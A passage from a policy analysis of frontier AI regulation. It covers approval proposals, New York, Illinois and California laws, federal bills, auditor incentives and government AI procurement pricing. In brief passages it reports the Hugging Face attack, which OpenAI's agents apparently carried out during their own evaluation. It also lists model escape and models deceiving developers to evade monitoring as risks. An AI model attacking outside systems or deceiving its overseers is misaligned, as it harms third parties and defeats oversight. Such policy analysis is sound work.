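An authority can't certify a model as safe without defining "safe." Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024), which Salvador quotes at length, argues that approval works with large samples and well-defined risks, and that AI offers neither. Regulators also tend to base standards on the worst harm they have already seen, which could leave them unprepared for new kinds of harm. The evidence they rely on comes from companies that have a reason to slant it.

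Salvador largely agrees. He thinks that writing the requirements and proving that a model meets them are both deep problems. The FAA can require that the expected number of casualties from a commercial space launch not exceed 0.0001, but nobody can calculate such a figure for a frontier model. Even a long list of separate requirements could miss a failure caused by several small problems at once.

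One reply is that regulators can manage without exact probabilities. Where risk is already below a clearly unacceptable level, they could require developers to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. They could also begin with broad principles and make the rules more precise as they gain experience. Carpenter and Ezell themselves see one advantage in approval, because a company that will need many more approvals has a strong reason to be honest about the current one.

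The objection defeats any promise of general safety, but it is much weaker against a narrower approval. In that kind of approval, the authority states that it tested for a few named dangers by published methods and found the remaining risk acceptable for a stated group of users. Sexton comes close to this position when he calls a finding of safety an assessment and not a scientific fact.

### Delay and its benefits

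*Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro's May 2026 article for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, argues that reviews would take too long. Companies develop models in months, while Castro says the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. Salvador based his design on that FAA process.

Salvador tries to save time by having officials write the requirements while the company trains the model. He also expects reviews to get faster with practice, as they did at the FDA, where the median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. But 11 months would be far too long for AI. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 just 12 weeks after Fable 5, so even a three-month review would have ended after the successor was ready. Salvador considers the effect of delay on America's lead in AI another deep problem.

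Castro's other claim, that approval wouldn't improve safety, is less convincing. He says the deeper problem is insecure software, which criminals already exploit without advanced AI, and governments should concentrate on fixing it. But fixing software takes time, and delaying a model's release would give defenders more of it if they could use the model in the meantime. Castro would rather give CAISI more money and keep its testing voluntary, which could bring much of the same benefit as long as companies keep taking part. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what a company would do if testers found a serious problem when a competitor was about to launch, since voluntary testing couldn't stop the company from releasing its model anyway.

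### Retaliation and speech

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) expects that an agency with the power to block products would favour established companies and punish politically unpopular ones. He thinks the danger is especially high for AI because people use it to create expressive content. Castro compares models to software and publishing, and points out that the United States has long rejected government approval before publication. Even the narrow rule that former national security officials must submit their books for review has led to years of disputes.

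Yet Londoño thinks the informal system of 2026 may be worse than an "FDA for AI". Under a process set up by Congress, officials would at least have to give public reasons, and companies and scientists could criticise and appeal decisions. He wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and limits what officials can do. In October he warned again, in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026), that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits. Sexton shares some of this concern and sees private auditors as a possible protection, though he admits that auditors who depend on developers for their fees could approve models without proper scrutiny.

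The severity of the speech problem depends on what the authority tests. Officials can check whether a model can break into a network without judging anyone's opinions. But Salvador would also set requirements on bias and misinformation, which could require officials to judge opinions. China's register shows how far a government can take content rules. A law could reduce the danger by limiting the panel to named physical and cyber risks and forbidding it to consider lawful opinions.

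Officials could still punish a company by working slowly, so the panel would also need a deadline. Anthropic would go further and take the final decision away from officials. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft under which the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge. The judge would need to see a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape. That would protect developers well against retaliation, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in such protection. The draft would also put the burden of proof back on the government, whereas approval is meant to put it on developers.

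### Large firms, small firms and scope

Large companies can spread the cost of an application over more sales, and they usually know the regulator better. Salvador considers this a shallow problem, arguing that few small companies can afford to train a frontier model and that the government could subsidise those that can, perhaps with fees from the largest applicants. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* suggests lighter duties for less important systems, and supervised test environments where small and open-source developers could experiment.

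Salvador's answer depends on small companies being unable to afford to train models that meet his threshold. He cites a projection that training a model with the capabilities implied by that threshold would cost about $1 million by 2028, down from more than $150 million in 2024. If the agency lowered the threshold to keep covering such models, thousands of small developers might need full approval. If it didn't, models as capable as those that first concerned it would escape review. Separate tests for particular dangers would help, because a small company whose model can't do anything dangerous could leave the process early.

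India introduced a permission rule with no clear scope in March 2024 and dropped it about two weeks later. Its technology ministry had issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The advisory set no threshold of size or capability and described no test, so a startup's chatbot seemed as likely to need permission as a frontier model. Founders and investors objected, and a minister said the rule was aimed at large platforms, not startups. The ministry then replaced the advisory with one that kept warning labels but didn't require permission.

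### Foreign and open-weight models

A national authority can refuse to let a foreign company sell a model in its market, but it can do little about model weights posted on a foreign website. Castro therefore expects an American approval requirement to burden American companies while determined criminals get similar abilities elsewhere. He compares such a requirement to restricting encryption in mainstream American products. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* also warns that developers may move to countries with weaker rules, and proposes loosely coordinated standards and a link to export controls.

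The protection a national approval requirement provides depends on how far the best downloadable models lag behind the model under review. If a foreign developer will publish equally capable weights in six months, refusing the domestic model delays access to those capabilities by at most six months. That may be enough time to repair important software, but it is too short to justify a permanent ban. If comparable weights are already available, a refusal achieves very little.

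Approval lets officials stop a domestic developer from publishing a model's weights before the first copy leaves the company, which no later remedy can do. Under Salvador's plan, testers would have to use the methods available to people who will have the model. For open weights, those include fine-tuning that removes the safeguards. A developer could therefore win approval for a hosted product but be refused permission to publish the same model.

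## American laws and bills that register developers and evaluators

Officials who approve models one at a time have to decide what counts as a new model and finish each review before the next release. A state can avoid both problems by listing the companies that build frontier models, or the outside examiners who check those companies, instead of the models. New York, Illinois and California completed laws of this kind in 2026. Congress has not passed any of the stronger proposals before it.

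### The case for listing the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares medicines with banking. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve it as a product. But a bank's safe product can become risky overnight if the bank's internal processes fail. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking, because the safety of a widely used model depends on constant monitoring by its developer.

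They also point to risks that don't come from any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of how to make pathogens could be combined with a weaker model that has it. An authority that approved each model separately could miss this danger.

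Their other arguments are about measurement. If a law counts training computation, someone has to decide whether to include the computation used to generate artificial training data, or the part of a run that failed and had to be repeated. Companies would prefer answers that keep them below the threshold, and each state might decide differently. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, was better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If a law applied only to models with dangerous properties, a developer could avoid it by not looking for those properties.

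Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording for a law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year or plans to spend that much this year. The company might report at regular intervals on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in all its models, including those still in training, so nobody would have to decide whether an update had created a new model. It might also report major decisions between those regular reports.

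A company could try to stay below the limit by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that evasion would be obvious among so few developers. They have no good answer to a second objection, that small companies may eventually build very dangerous models too. The comparison with banking is also weak for open weights. Published weights are more like a drug that has left the factory, because the developer can do little to make them safer.

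### Private certifiers and protection from lawsuits

Ball has separately proposed that government should license private certifiers and let developers choose among them. A developer that opted in would have to meet its certifier's published standards and pass an audit each year. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of a model could not sue the developer for damages.

Ball reasons that a fraudster's victims can't sue the telephone company, and that AI will become just as basic a service. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers, or harm from a company's own use of its models. Victims could therefore still sue OpenAI over an incident like the Hugging Face attack, which its agents carried out during its own evaluation. But someone harmed by a customer's misuse could not sue the developer for ordinary negligence, even though the developer is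 best placed to prevent that misuse. Ball suggests a milder version in which full protection ends at, say, $500 million in damage. Above that, courts would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise.

Certifiers could compete for clients by being lenient. To prevent this, Ball would let the government revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove the protection from all of its clients and so give careful companies a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But the threat may not be credible. Khan (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology. If three of them used the same certifier, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, including companies that had done nothing wrong.

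### New York's register of developers

New York's RAISE Act creates a register of companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Paypers reports that large frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register through a state portal by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. A developer is "large" if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A new laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on research but sells nothing would fall below that threshold, though Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it.

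Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that a large developer must file a disclosure statement with New York's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company, gives its contact details, and names its owners if it is privately or closely held. It doesn't have to list the company's models; information about those comes from the safety framework and transparency reports that the company must publish. The company also pays a share of the department's costs.

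Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The report gives the date, describes what happened and why it qualifies, and states whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists some of the incidents that qualify:

- a catastrophic risk materialises;
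- the developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke deception.

The Hugging Face attack might not have met any of these conditions, because nobody was hurt and the last condition would apply only if the agents had deceived OpenAI itself. An authority that wants to learn from such near misses needs a broader definition.

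The penalties are small for companies of this size. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* reports that lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. A company that doesn't file its disclosure pays $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the revenue that makes a developer "large". The state says it may take other action against companies that fail to register, but has not explained what action.

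A new state office, DIGIT, administers the law and can write further rules. According to Davis Polk, DIGIT can also accept federal law or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports. Hochul has opened an evaluation centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, to test advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. The centre could give officials evidence that doesn't come from the developers. However, companies register by filing, so they wouldn't have to pass the centre's tests first.

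### Illinois requires audits

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, SB 315, has the same $500 million revenue threshold as New York's. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year.

The auditor reports on whether the company has complied with the law's provisions on safety frameworks, and makes recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026). The law also covers the auditor's access and the publication of results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalties are the same as in New York (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

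Illinois will also receive information about models that the public can't use. According to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), developers must regularly send the state's emergency management agency summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. They must report critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days.

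The weakness of the Illinois audit is that the company writes the framework it is audited against. A company might promise 200 hours of expert testing to find out whether its model could help someone make a pathogen. An auditor can confirm that the testing took place, but the company would pass even if 2,000 hours were needed.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), separates two kinds of assurance. "Compliance assurance" checks whether a company follows its framework, and "adequacy assurance" checks whether the framework meets a minimum federal standard. Private examiners could eventually do much of the compliance checking, but ARI would always leave adequacy to government.

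### California registers the auditors

California passed two laws on examiners in September 2026. From 1 January 2029, one of them, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), bars anyone not on a state register from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit". The term covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state AI law.

This is a positive list of auditors that is easy to join. An applicant gives its name and contact details, the laws under which it works, any certifications, and a description of up to 500 words. It must submit its standard procedure, including the basis for any claims about accuracy, though it can redact trade secrets. The law doesn't require the agency to test an applicant's competence, and the register must carry a notice that the state does not endorse anyone on it. The notice avoids the misleading "stamp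 of approval" in the 2024 proposal for a model registry.

Most of the law's requirements apply after registration. An auditor must disclose the limitations of its audit report, including any evidence or access it did not get, and keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. It can't audit its own work, or a company in which it has an interest that would impair its independence. It can't assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem.

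An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy the law's independence rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

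Latham & Watkins notes that the Illinois audit requirement has no equivalent in California or New York. California will therefore register AI auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire one. The Illinois audits will begin a year before California's register does, and an auditor who does only Illinois audits probably won't need to register in California.

The second law, SB 813, is more selective. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state will designate "independent verification organizations" with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must begin selecting and regulating them by the start of 2028, and working groups will help it identify standards. The framework is voluntary, according to the California Senate page of the bill's author.

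SB 813 was originally much closer to Ball's proposal. The attorney general would have licensed private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify models and withdraw certification from any that fell short. In lawsuits over injury or property damage, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Legislators dropped that presumption, which was the main reason for developers to volunteer for certification. Companies may still want an assessment to reassure customers or insurers, but nobody yet knows how many will.

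### Who could stop a model

The state laws rely on disclosure, reports and audits. The federal proposals differ mainly in whether anyone could stop a model, and how.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Required finding | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | The law itself would bar deployment | The developer has not complied with a federal evaluation programme | The bar would not depend on a court order |
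| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Nobody, through the evaluation process | None, because evaluators only recommend changes | Developers stay liable for severe harm |
| Anthropic's draft bill, reported in November 2026 | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A near-term risk of very large harm from a listed cause | The judge decides first |
| ARI's blueprint | Named senior officials | Present or imminent severe harm | The order lapses after 72 hours unless officials ask a court to extend it |

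The bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closest to an approval system. Developers would have to comply with a programme, but that would not necessarily mean passing a test, so the bill's strictness would depend on what the programme required.

OpenAI proposes requiring an evaluation by CAISI, the federal testing centre, before the most capable models go on sale. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. For example, if five companies each submitted a model in the same month and CAISI could finish only two evaluations in time, the other three models could launch without a completed review.

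Khan concludes that "mandatory" here means something closer to "advisory", and that the requirement is weakest when CAISI is busiest. She suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. She also objects that publishing the findings doesn't prevent a catastrophe and that liability can't undo one. OpenAI's design does keep a single official from censoring releases, which she considers a legitimate aim. Another House proposal, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan expects the main constraints to be specialist staff and classified computing facilities, more than ordinary computing power.

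Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could suspend a model only after persuading a judge that there was a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties. According to Baker Botts, the bill would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Commerce would probably have struggled to show that level of risk in June, when it suspended Fable 5 over a bypass that Anthropic said exposed only routine defensive work. The bill would thus protect Anthropic, along with every other developer, from a similar suspension.

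Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in a statement on 30 November for the government to have the power to block both releases and internal use under a defined procedure. Power over internal use matters because blocking public releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. ARI's emergency power would also cover development and internal use, and it would take effect immediately, whereas Anthropic's draft would let the model stay in use until the judge ruled. That difference could be decisive if a developer was about to publish a model's weights.

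None of these proposals is law. Senators introduced the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, but Baker Botts describes Anthropic's text as an early, private draft, and the plans from OpenAI and ARI are not bills.

OpenAI also proposes that federal law replace state laws on the same frontier risks, and Anthropic's draft would override some of them. Khan warns that if Congress overrode state laws before CAISI had working tests, companies would be free of the state rules before the federal ones could function. ARI would avoid this gap by letting states set rules stricter than the federal minimum.

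### Examiners who depend on developers

An examiner that a developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. In simple financial terms, leniency pays if

(chance that a strict report loses the client × future fees) > (chance of being caught × cost of being caught)

Suppose an auditor expects $10 million in future fees from a developer and thinks a strict report has a 50 percent chance of losing them. A strict report would therefore cost it $5 million on average. If the auditor has a 5 percent chance of being caught writing a lenient report, the penalty must exceed $100 million ($5 million ÷ 0.05) to outweigh that loss. This invented example shows why small fines may not deter lenient reports. The safeguards in each text affect different parts of this calculation.

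| Text | Main safeguard against leniency | What remains weak |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The law provides for publication of audit results | The developer hires the auditor and writes the framework |
| California AB 1405 | Independence rules, ten years of records, protected whistleblowers and removal from the register | A fee from the audited company is not in itself a conflict, and a job there can follow the audit |
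| Ball's proposal | All of a lax certifier's clients can lose their legal protection | Government may hesitate to punish so many companies |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI certifies technical assessors | The developer still hires the compliance auditor |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered evaluators must report any "imminent enumerated risk" to Commerce within 72 hours | The duty does not reach less immediate dangers |
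| ARI's blueprint | Government examines every developer first, and later assigns one of two private examiners | Government needs enough skilled staff |

Records and whistleblowers make an auditor's misconduct more likely to be caught, and removal from a register increases the penalty. Khan suggests rotating auditors, which would reduce the fees at stake. If the auditor in the example expected only $2 million more from the client, a punishment of just over $20 million would be enough to deter misconduct.

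ARI's plan deals with the cause more directly, because a developer can't dismiss an examiner that the government has assigned. In the plan's last phase, each developer would have two examiners for each type of risk, one that it chose and one that it didn't. A large difference between their reports would draw attention to the lenient one. The government would still do some examinations itself to check the private examiners' work.

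Khan questions whether frontier AI needs private auditors. Government usually accredits private assessors when it has too many assessments to do itself, as with the cloud services that federal agencies buy. Frontier AI has only about five developers, so officials could assess them directly. These officials would not depend on developers' fees and could use classified information. But the government would need to recruit from the same few companies, so rules on conflicts of interest would still matter. On independence alone, government examination is the stronger choice while there are so few developers. The case for private examiners will get stronger if the number of models and internal uses grows faster than the government's staff.

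### The charge of protecting incumbents

Several of these proposals come from companies that the rules would govern, which raises the suspicion that the rules would keep competitors out. Khan compares the proposed audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. If they cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 1 percent of it on them, while a company with $50 billion would spend 0.01 percent.

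OpenAI says the rules should address only the most serious risks and should not lock "today's industry structure into law". Anthropic's framework would likewise exempt smaller companies. According to Baker Botts, it would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual research spending exceeds $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high threshold reduces pressure towards industry concentration, because startups can experiment without the costs of compliance.

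A threshold protects startups far below it but does little for a company about to cross it. Khan objects that OpenAI's blueprint sets neither a precise threshold nor a rule on who pays, so nobody can tell how much it would protect smaller companies. A law could phase in the duties or charge fees in proportion to revenue.

Large developers could also gain an advantage through the tests. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would write the test methods, but would develop them with frontier developers and rely partly on the companies' own measurements. A company that helped choose a benchmark could influence what counts as dangerous, even if the law treated every company equally. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, and proposes that it publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final decision on their content.

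## Price and terms of access

None of the AI registers described so far sets the price of a listed model. A state could influence prices by bargaining as a buyer, attaching conditions to a listing or other approval, or limiting prices by law. Only bargaining is in regular use for frontier models.

| Source of leverage | Use in Australian medicines policy | Use for frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| The state as buyer | The government negotiates the price of each medicine it subsidises | US purchasing agreements since 2025 |
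| Conditions on a listing or approval | A medicine joins the subsidy list only on agreed terms | Security conditions on US federal purchases; conditions on price and supply are only proposals |
| Price law | The law cuts the prices of subsidised medicines 5, 10 and 15 years after listing | No such law appears to exist |

A government can negotiate only over the access it pays for, so a discount for civil servants doesn't help a small business that uses the same model. A law regulating prices could protect private customers too, but it would give a developer more reason to stay out of the country.

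### The one-dollar agreements

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other US government agencies can use. In August 2025 it added ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to its main purchasing catalogue, the Multiple Award Schedule. Under a programme called OneGov, it then announced a price of $1 per agency for ChatGPT (GSA, 2025) and, six days later, a $1 deal for Claude (GSA, 2025). Google's price was lower, at $0.47 per agency for a year of Gemini.

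The low prices let agencies try the products without a long purchasing process. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* reports that by May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, giving about 3.4 million people access to AI tools. The terms in late November 2026 come from GSA's *Buy SI* page for government buyers ("SI" stands for super intelligence).

| Product | Price | Until | Eligible buyers |
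|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off tokens | December 2028 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
| Claude Enterprise | 40% off tokens | January 2029 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Federal agencies |
| Grok for Government Teams | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |
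| Perplexity Enterprise Pro | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |

OpenAI was the first to replace its $1 offer. Its new agreement runs for 27 months from October 2026 and has no minimum spend. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, OpenAI also waived a $15 monthly fee per user and said the deal would extend access to about 23 million people. Anthropic first extended its $1 offer by a month (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*), then moved to discounted tokens as well. Google has kept its promotional price through two extensions, the second reported in November (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

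The second ChatGPT deal, at half the list price, would cost an agency far more than the first, which cost $1. If an agency had 1,000 employees who each used tokens with a list price of $20 a month (invented figures), it would pay $120,000 a year under the second deal (1,000 × $20 × 12 × 0.5).

GSA credits its AI agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) estimates savings of $1 billion from the new Claude discount alone. These figures are weak evidence of a good bargain, because the seller sets the list price and nobody knows how much agencies would have bought at that price. Anthropic's estimate also implies that governments will pay the company $1.5 billion, because a 40 percent discount saves $1 billion on purchases worth $2.5 billion at list price.

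Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, argues that habit already locks federal workers in. Employees keep their projects in one product and get used to it, so switching is disruptive even when it is technically easy. She notes that federal purchasing rules already include warnings about sellers who price below cost to get in, and predicts that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal". She advises agencies to secure later terms, and keep the ability to leave, while the seller is still trying to win their business. FedScoop's account draws on her remarks at a webinar and a paper she published in March.

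The autumn agreements only partly support her prediction. Agencies lost the symbolic prices but got large discounts, and with no minimum spend, they can take their work to a competitor. However, Anthropic reports that usage of its products by federal civilian agencies has grown about 20-fold in a year. A better test will come when the OpenAI and Anthropic discounts expire within weeks of each other, around the end of 2028.

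### A purchasing list as a punishment

Officials can also use a purchasing list for reasons unrelated to price. On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to loosen its limits on military uses of Claude, President Trump told agencies to stop using the company's technology. GSA removed Anthropic from its catalogue and its AI testing platform the same day. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reports that GSA also terminated the OneGov deal. Claude's users at the time included Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which employs nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers.

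A federal court paused the president's directive on 26 March, and GSA restored Anthropic to the catalogue. The expanded agreement followed in October, although Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* notes that an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's separate supply-chain designation a month earlier. Agencies lost and regained a supplier without any new test result. A public payment list for AI would need rules on removal as strict as its rules on admission, including written reasons and time for users to switch to another system.

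Conditions on purchases can also be political. A presidential order requires federal agencies to consider "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" when they choose a model. *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* (Frazier and Reddie, 2026) points out that agencies have no standard way to evaluate these qualities and no clear rule on how much bias should disqualify a model.

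### Australia's position

Australia bargains hard over medicines, but it has no comparable system for AI and buys all its frontier access abroad. *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026), a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, argues that the country depends on the United States because only American and Chinese companies build frontier models, and security concerns rule out Chinese ones for the most important uses. Data centres in Australia don't remove this dependence, because American companies control most of the chips and cloud services inside them. The government's own GovAI platform runs on Amazon and Microsoft services.

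Merchant thinks Australia should accept this dependence and negotiate better terms with three parties:

- The US government would exempt Australia from any export controls on frontier models. The deal should stand alone, because Washington tied a similar one with Britain to unrelated trade issues, which allowed it to suspend the deal.
- AI developers would give Australian customers the same models as American customers, at the same time, and agree to a price ceiling.
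- Data-centre companies would commit to terms on capacity, continuity and price for sensitive uses in return for planning approval and access to the electricity grid.

The price ceiling is the closest of these ideas to medicines pricing, though it would come from an agreement rather than a law. Existing agreements include no such ceiling. Australia's memorandum with Anthropic covers safety work, economic data and forecasts of infrastructure needs. Britain's agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit each company to deploying AI in government, but include no terms for the wider market.

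*Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* (2026), published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, argues for more independence. It proposes that foreign companies reserve a share of their Australian data centres' computing power for local use, and that the government take a stake in an Australian developer and become its main customer. It cites France as the example to follow. The French armed forces ministry signed an agreement with the French developer Mistral in December 2025, under which everything must run on French-controlled infrastructure and the data must stay within French jurisdiction.

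Merchant replies that even A$5 billion would buy a model well behind the frontier, and that Mistral is falling further behind. Her objection is strongest for cyber defence, where an attacker may have a better model. It is weaker for keeping government records or payments running during a cut-off, when a mediocre model is much better than none. The proposal to reserve computing power would offer only limited protection if Washington ordered a developer to stop serving Australia, because the reserved machines could run only models whose weights were already in the country.

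The Australian government hasn't adopted either plan. The Prime Minister's July 2026 media release, *AI in Australia's interests*, announces standards that the government expects to put into law early in 2027. Large data centres would have to pay for new power supplies and their grid connections, use water efficiently and cut their electricity use when the grid needs it. The release also promises protection for Australian writers and artists, but doesn't mention access to models or their price.

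Ed Husic, a former industry minister, has suggested a stronger bargain, in which AI companies would have to give Australian businesses privileged access to their technology as a condition of foreign investment approval (Mizen 2026, *Husic*). The state has leverage at that point because the company wants its approval. However, the company that builds a data centre often doesn't set the model's price, so Amazon could promise computing capacity but not cheap access to Claude. The state's leverage also shrinks once the approval is final, unless the conditions continue for as long as the data centre operates.

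### Why the token is a poor unit

A committee that wants to set a price has to choose what unit to charge for. The new American agreements charge by the token, which suits developers because tokens roughly track the computing power a request uses. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes the new Claude deal as a 40 percent discount on token-based usage. But buyers want finished work, and models differ in how many tokens they need to complete the same task.

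Suppose a developer releases a new model with a token price 20 percent below its predecessor's. If the new model also needs 25 percent fewer tokens for the same job, the job costs 40 percent less (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6). If it reasons at greater length and needs 50 percent more tokens, the job costs 20 percent more (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2), even though the token price is lower. The harness also affects the cost. When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, the higher-scoring harness cost about $7,000 less to run.

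A cap on the price per token would not limit the total bill, and a developer could recover lost revenue by releasing a model that generates more tokens. Every other pricing unit also has a problem.

| Unit | Who pays for unexpectedly heavy use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agency, for a flat fee | Developer | A very low fee is unlikely to outlast the promotion |
| User, per month | Developer, up to any usage limit | The state pays for people who rarely log in |
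| Token | State | The bill depends on how much the model writes and reasons |
| Completed case | Developer | Someone has to define a completed case and check it |
| Reserved computing capacity | State, if it needs more than it reserved | The state pays for machines that stand idle |

For repetitive work, such as sorting applications, the best pricing unit is the completed case, because that is what the state needs. Open-ended work, such as research or programming, does not divide naturally into cases, so a price per token with a monthly spending limit is probably the most practical choice.

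### How a committee could set a price

Suppose a government department uses model A to process claims, and a developer offers it the more accurate model B (all figures invented). Model A costs $2 a case and makes an error in 10 percent of cases. Model B makes an error in 6 percent. Each error costs $60 to correct. The committee can compare them by their full cost:

full cost per case = price + (error rate × cost of correcting an error)

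Including errors, A costs $2 + (0.10 × $60) = $8 a case. B's errors cost 0.06 × $60 = $3.60 a case, so the department could pay up to $8 − $3.60 = $4.40 a case for B, more than twice A's price, and be no worse off.

The most the department could pay without losing money is $4.40 per case, and at that price the developer would receive the whole benefit of the improvement. At an agreed price of $3, B's full cost would be $6.60, and the department would save $1.40 per case, or $1.4 million on a million cases. The lower limit is the developer's cost of supplying the model, which the committee would have to estimate or ask about.

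The method is like the cost-effectiveness ratio for medicines, except that both the costs and the benefit are in money. This makes it simpler but limits where it works. If a wrongly rejected claim leaves a family unable to pay rent, the $60 cost of having an official correct the file is a small part of the harm. The formula also assumes that somebody notices each error.

Uncertainty in the test results also affects the price. If B's 6 percent error rate comes from a trial with 30 errors in 500 cases, the 95 percent interval for its true error rate runs from about 4.2 to 8.4 percent. B could then be worth from about $2.94 to $5.46 a case, even if the committee knows A's error rate exactly. The committee could start near the bottom of that range and agree to raise the price if B performs well in use.

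### Comparators and changing versions

Real products would be much harder to price. Hill, Pulsford and colleagues (2026) examined the problem for NICE, which appraises medicines in England, in *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment*. They define frontier AI as technology whose effects and costs depend on how it is configured and which keeps changing after deployment. Their main example is an AI "copilot" in a patient record system, which might draft notes or find information for a doctor. NICE will probably have to produce guidance on general-purpose models in the near future, according to the University of Sheffield's *Review of evaluation challenges for novel AI technologies (‘Frontier AI’)*.

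Hill and colleagues call the choice of comparator "a substantive design choice, not a technical detail". AI often rearranges work instead of replacing one tool with another, and many studies compare an algorithm with other algorithms although the health service needs a comparison with current care. In the claims example, the department might still be using clerks. If a clerk's work costs $12 a case, including mistakes, B is worth up to $12 − $3.60 = $8.40 a case. The developer would want the committee to compare B with the clerk, while the department would prefer a comparison with model A. Under the rule for medicines, the committee would compare B with what the department would use if it didn't buy B.

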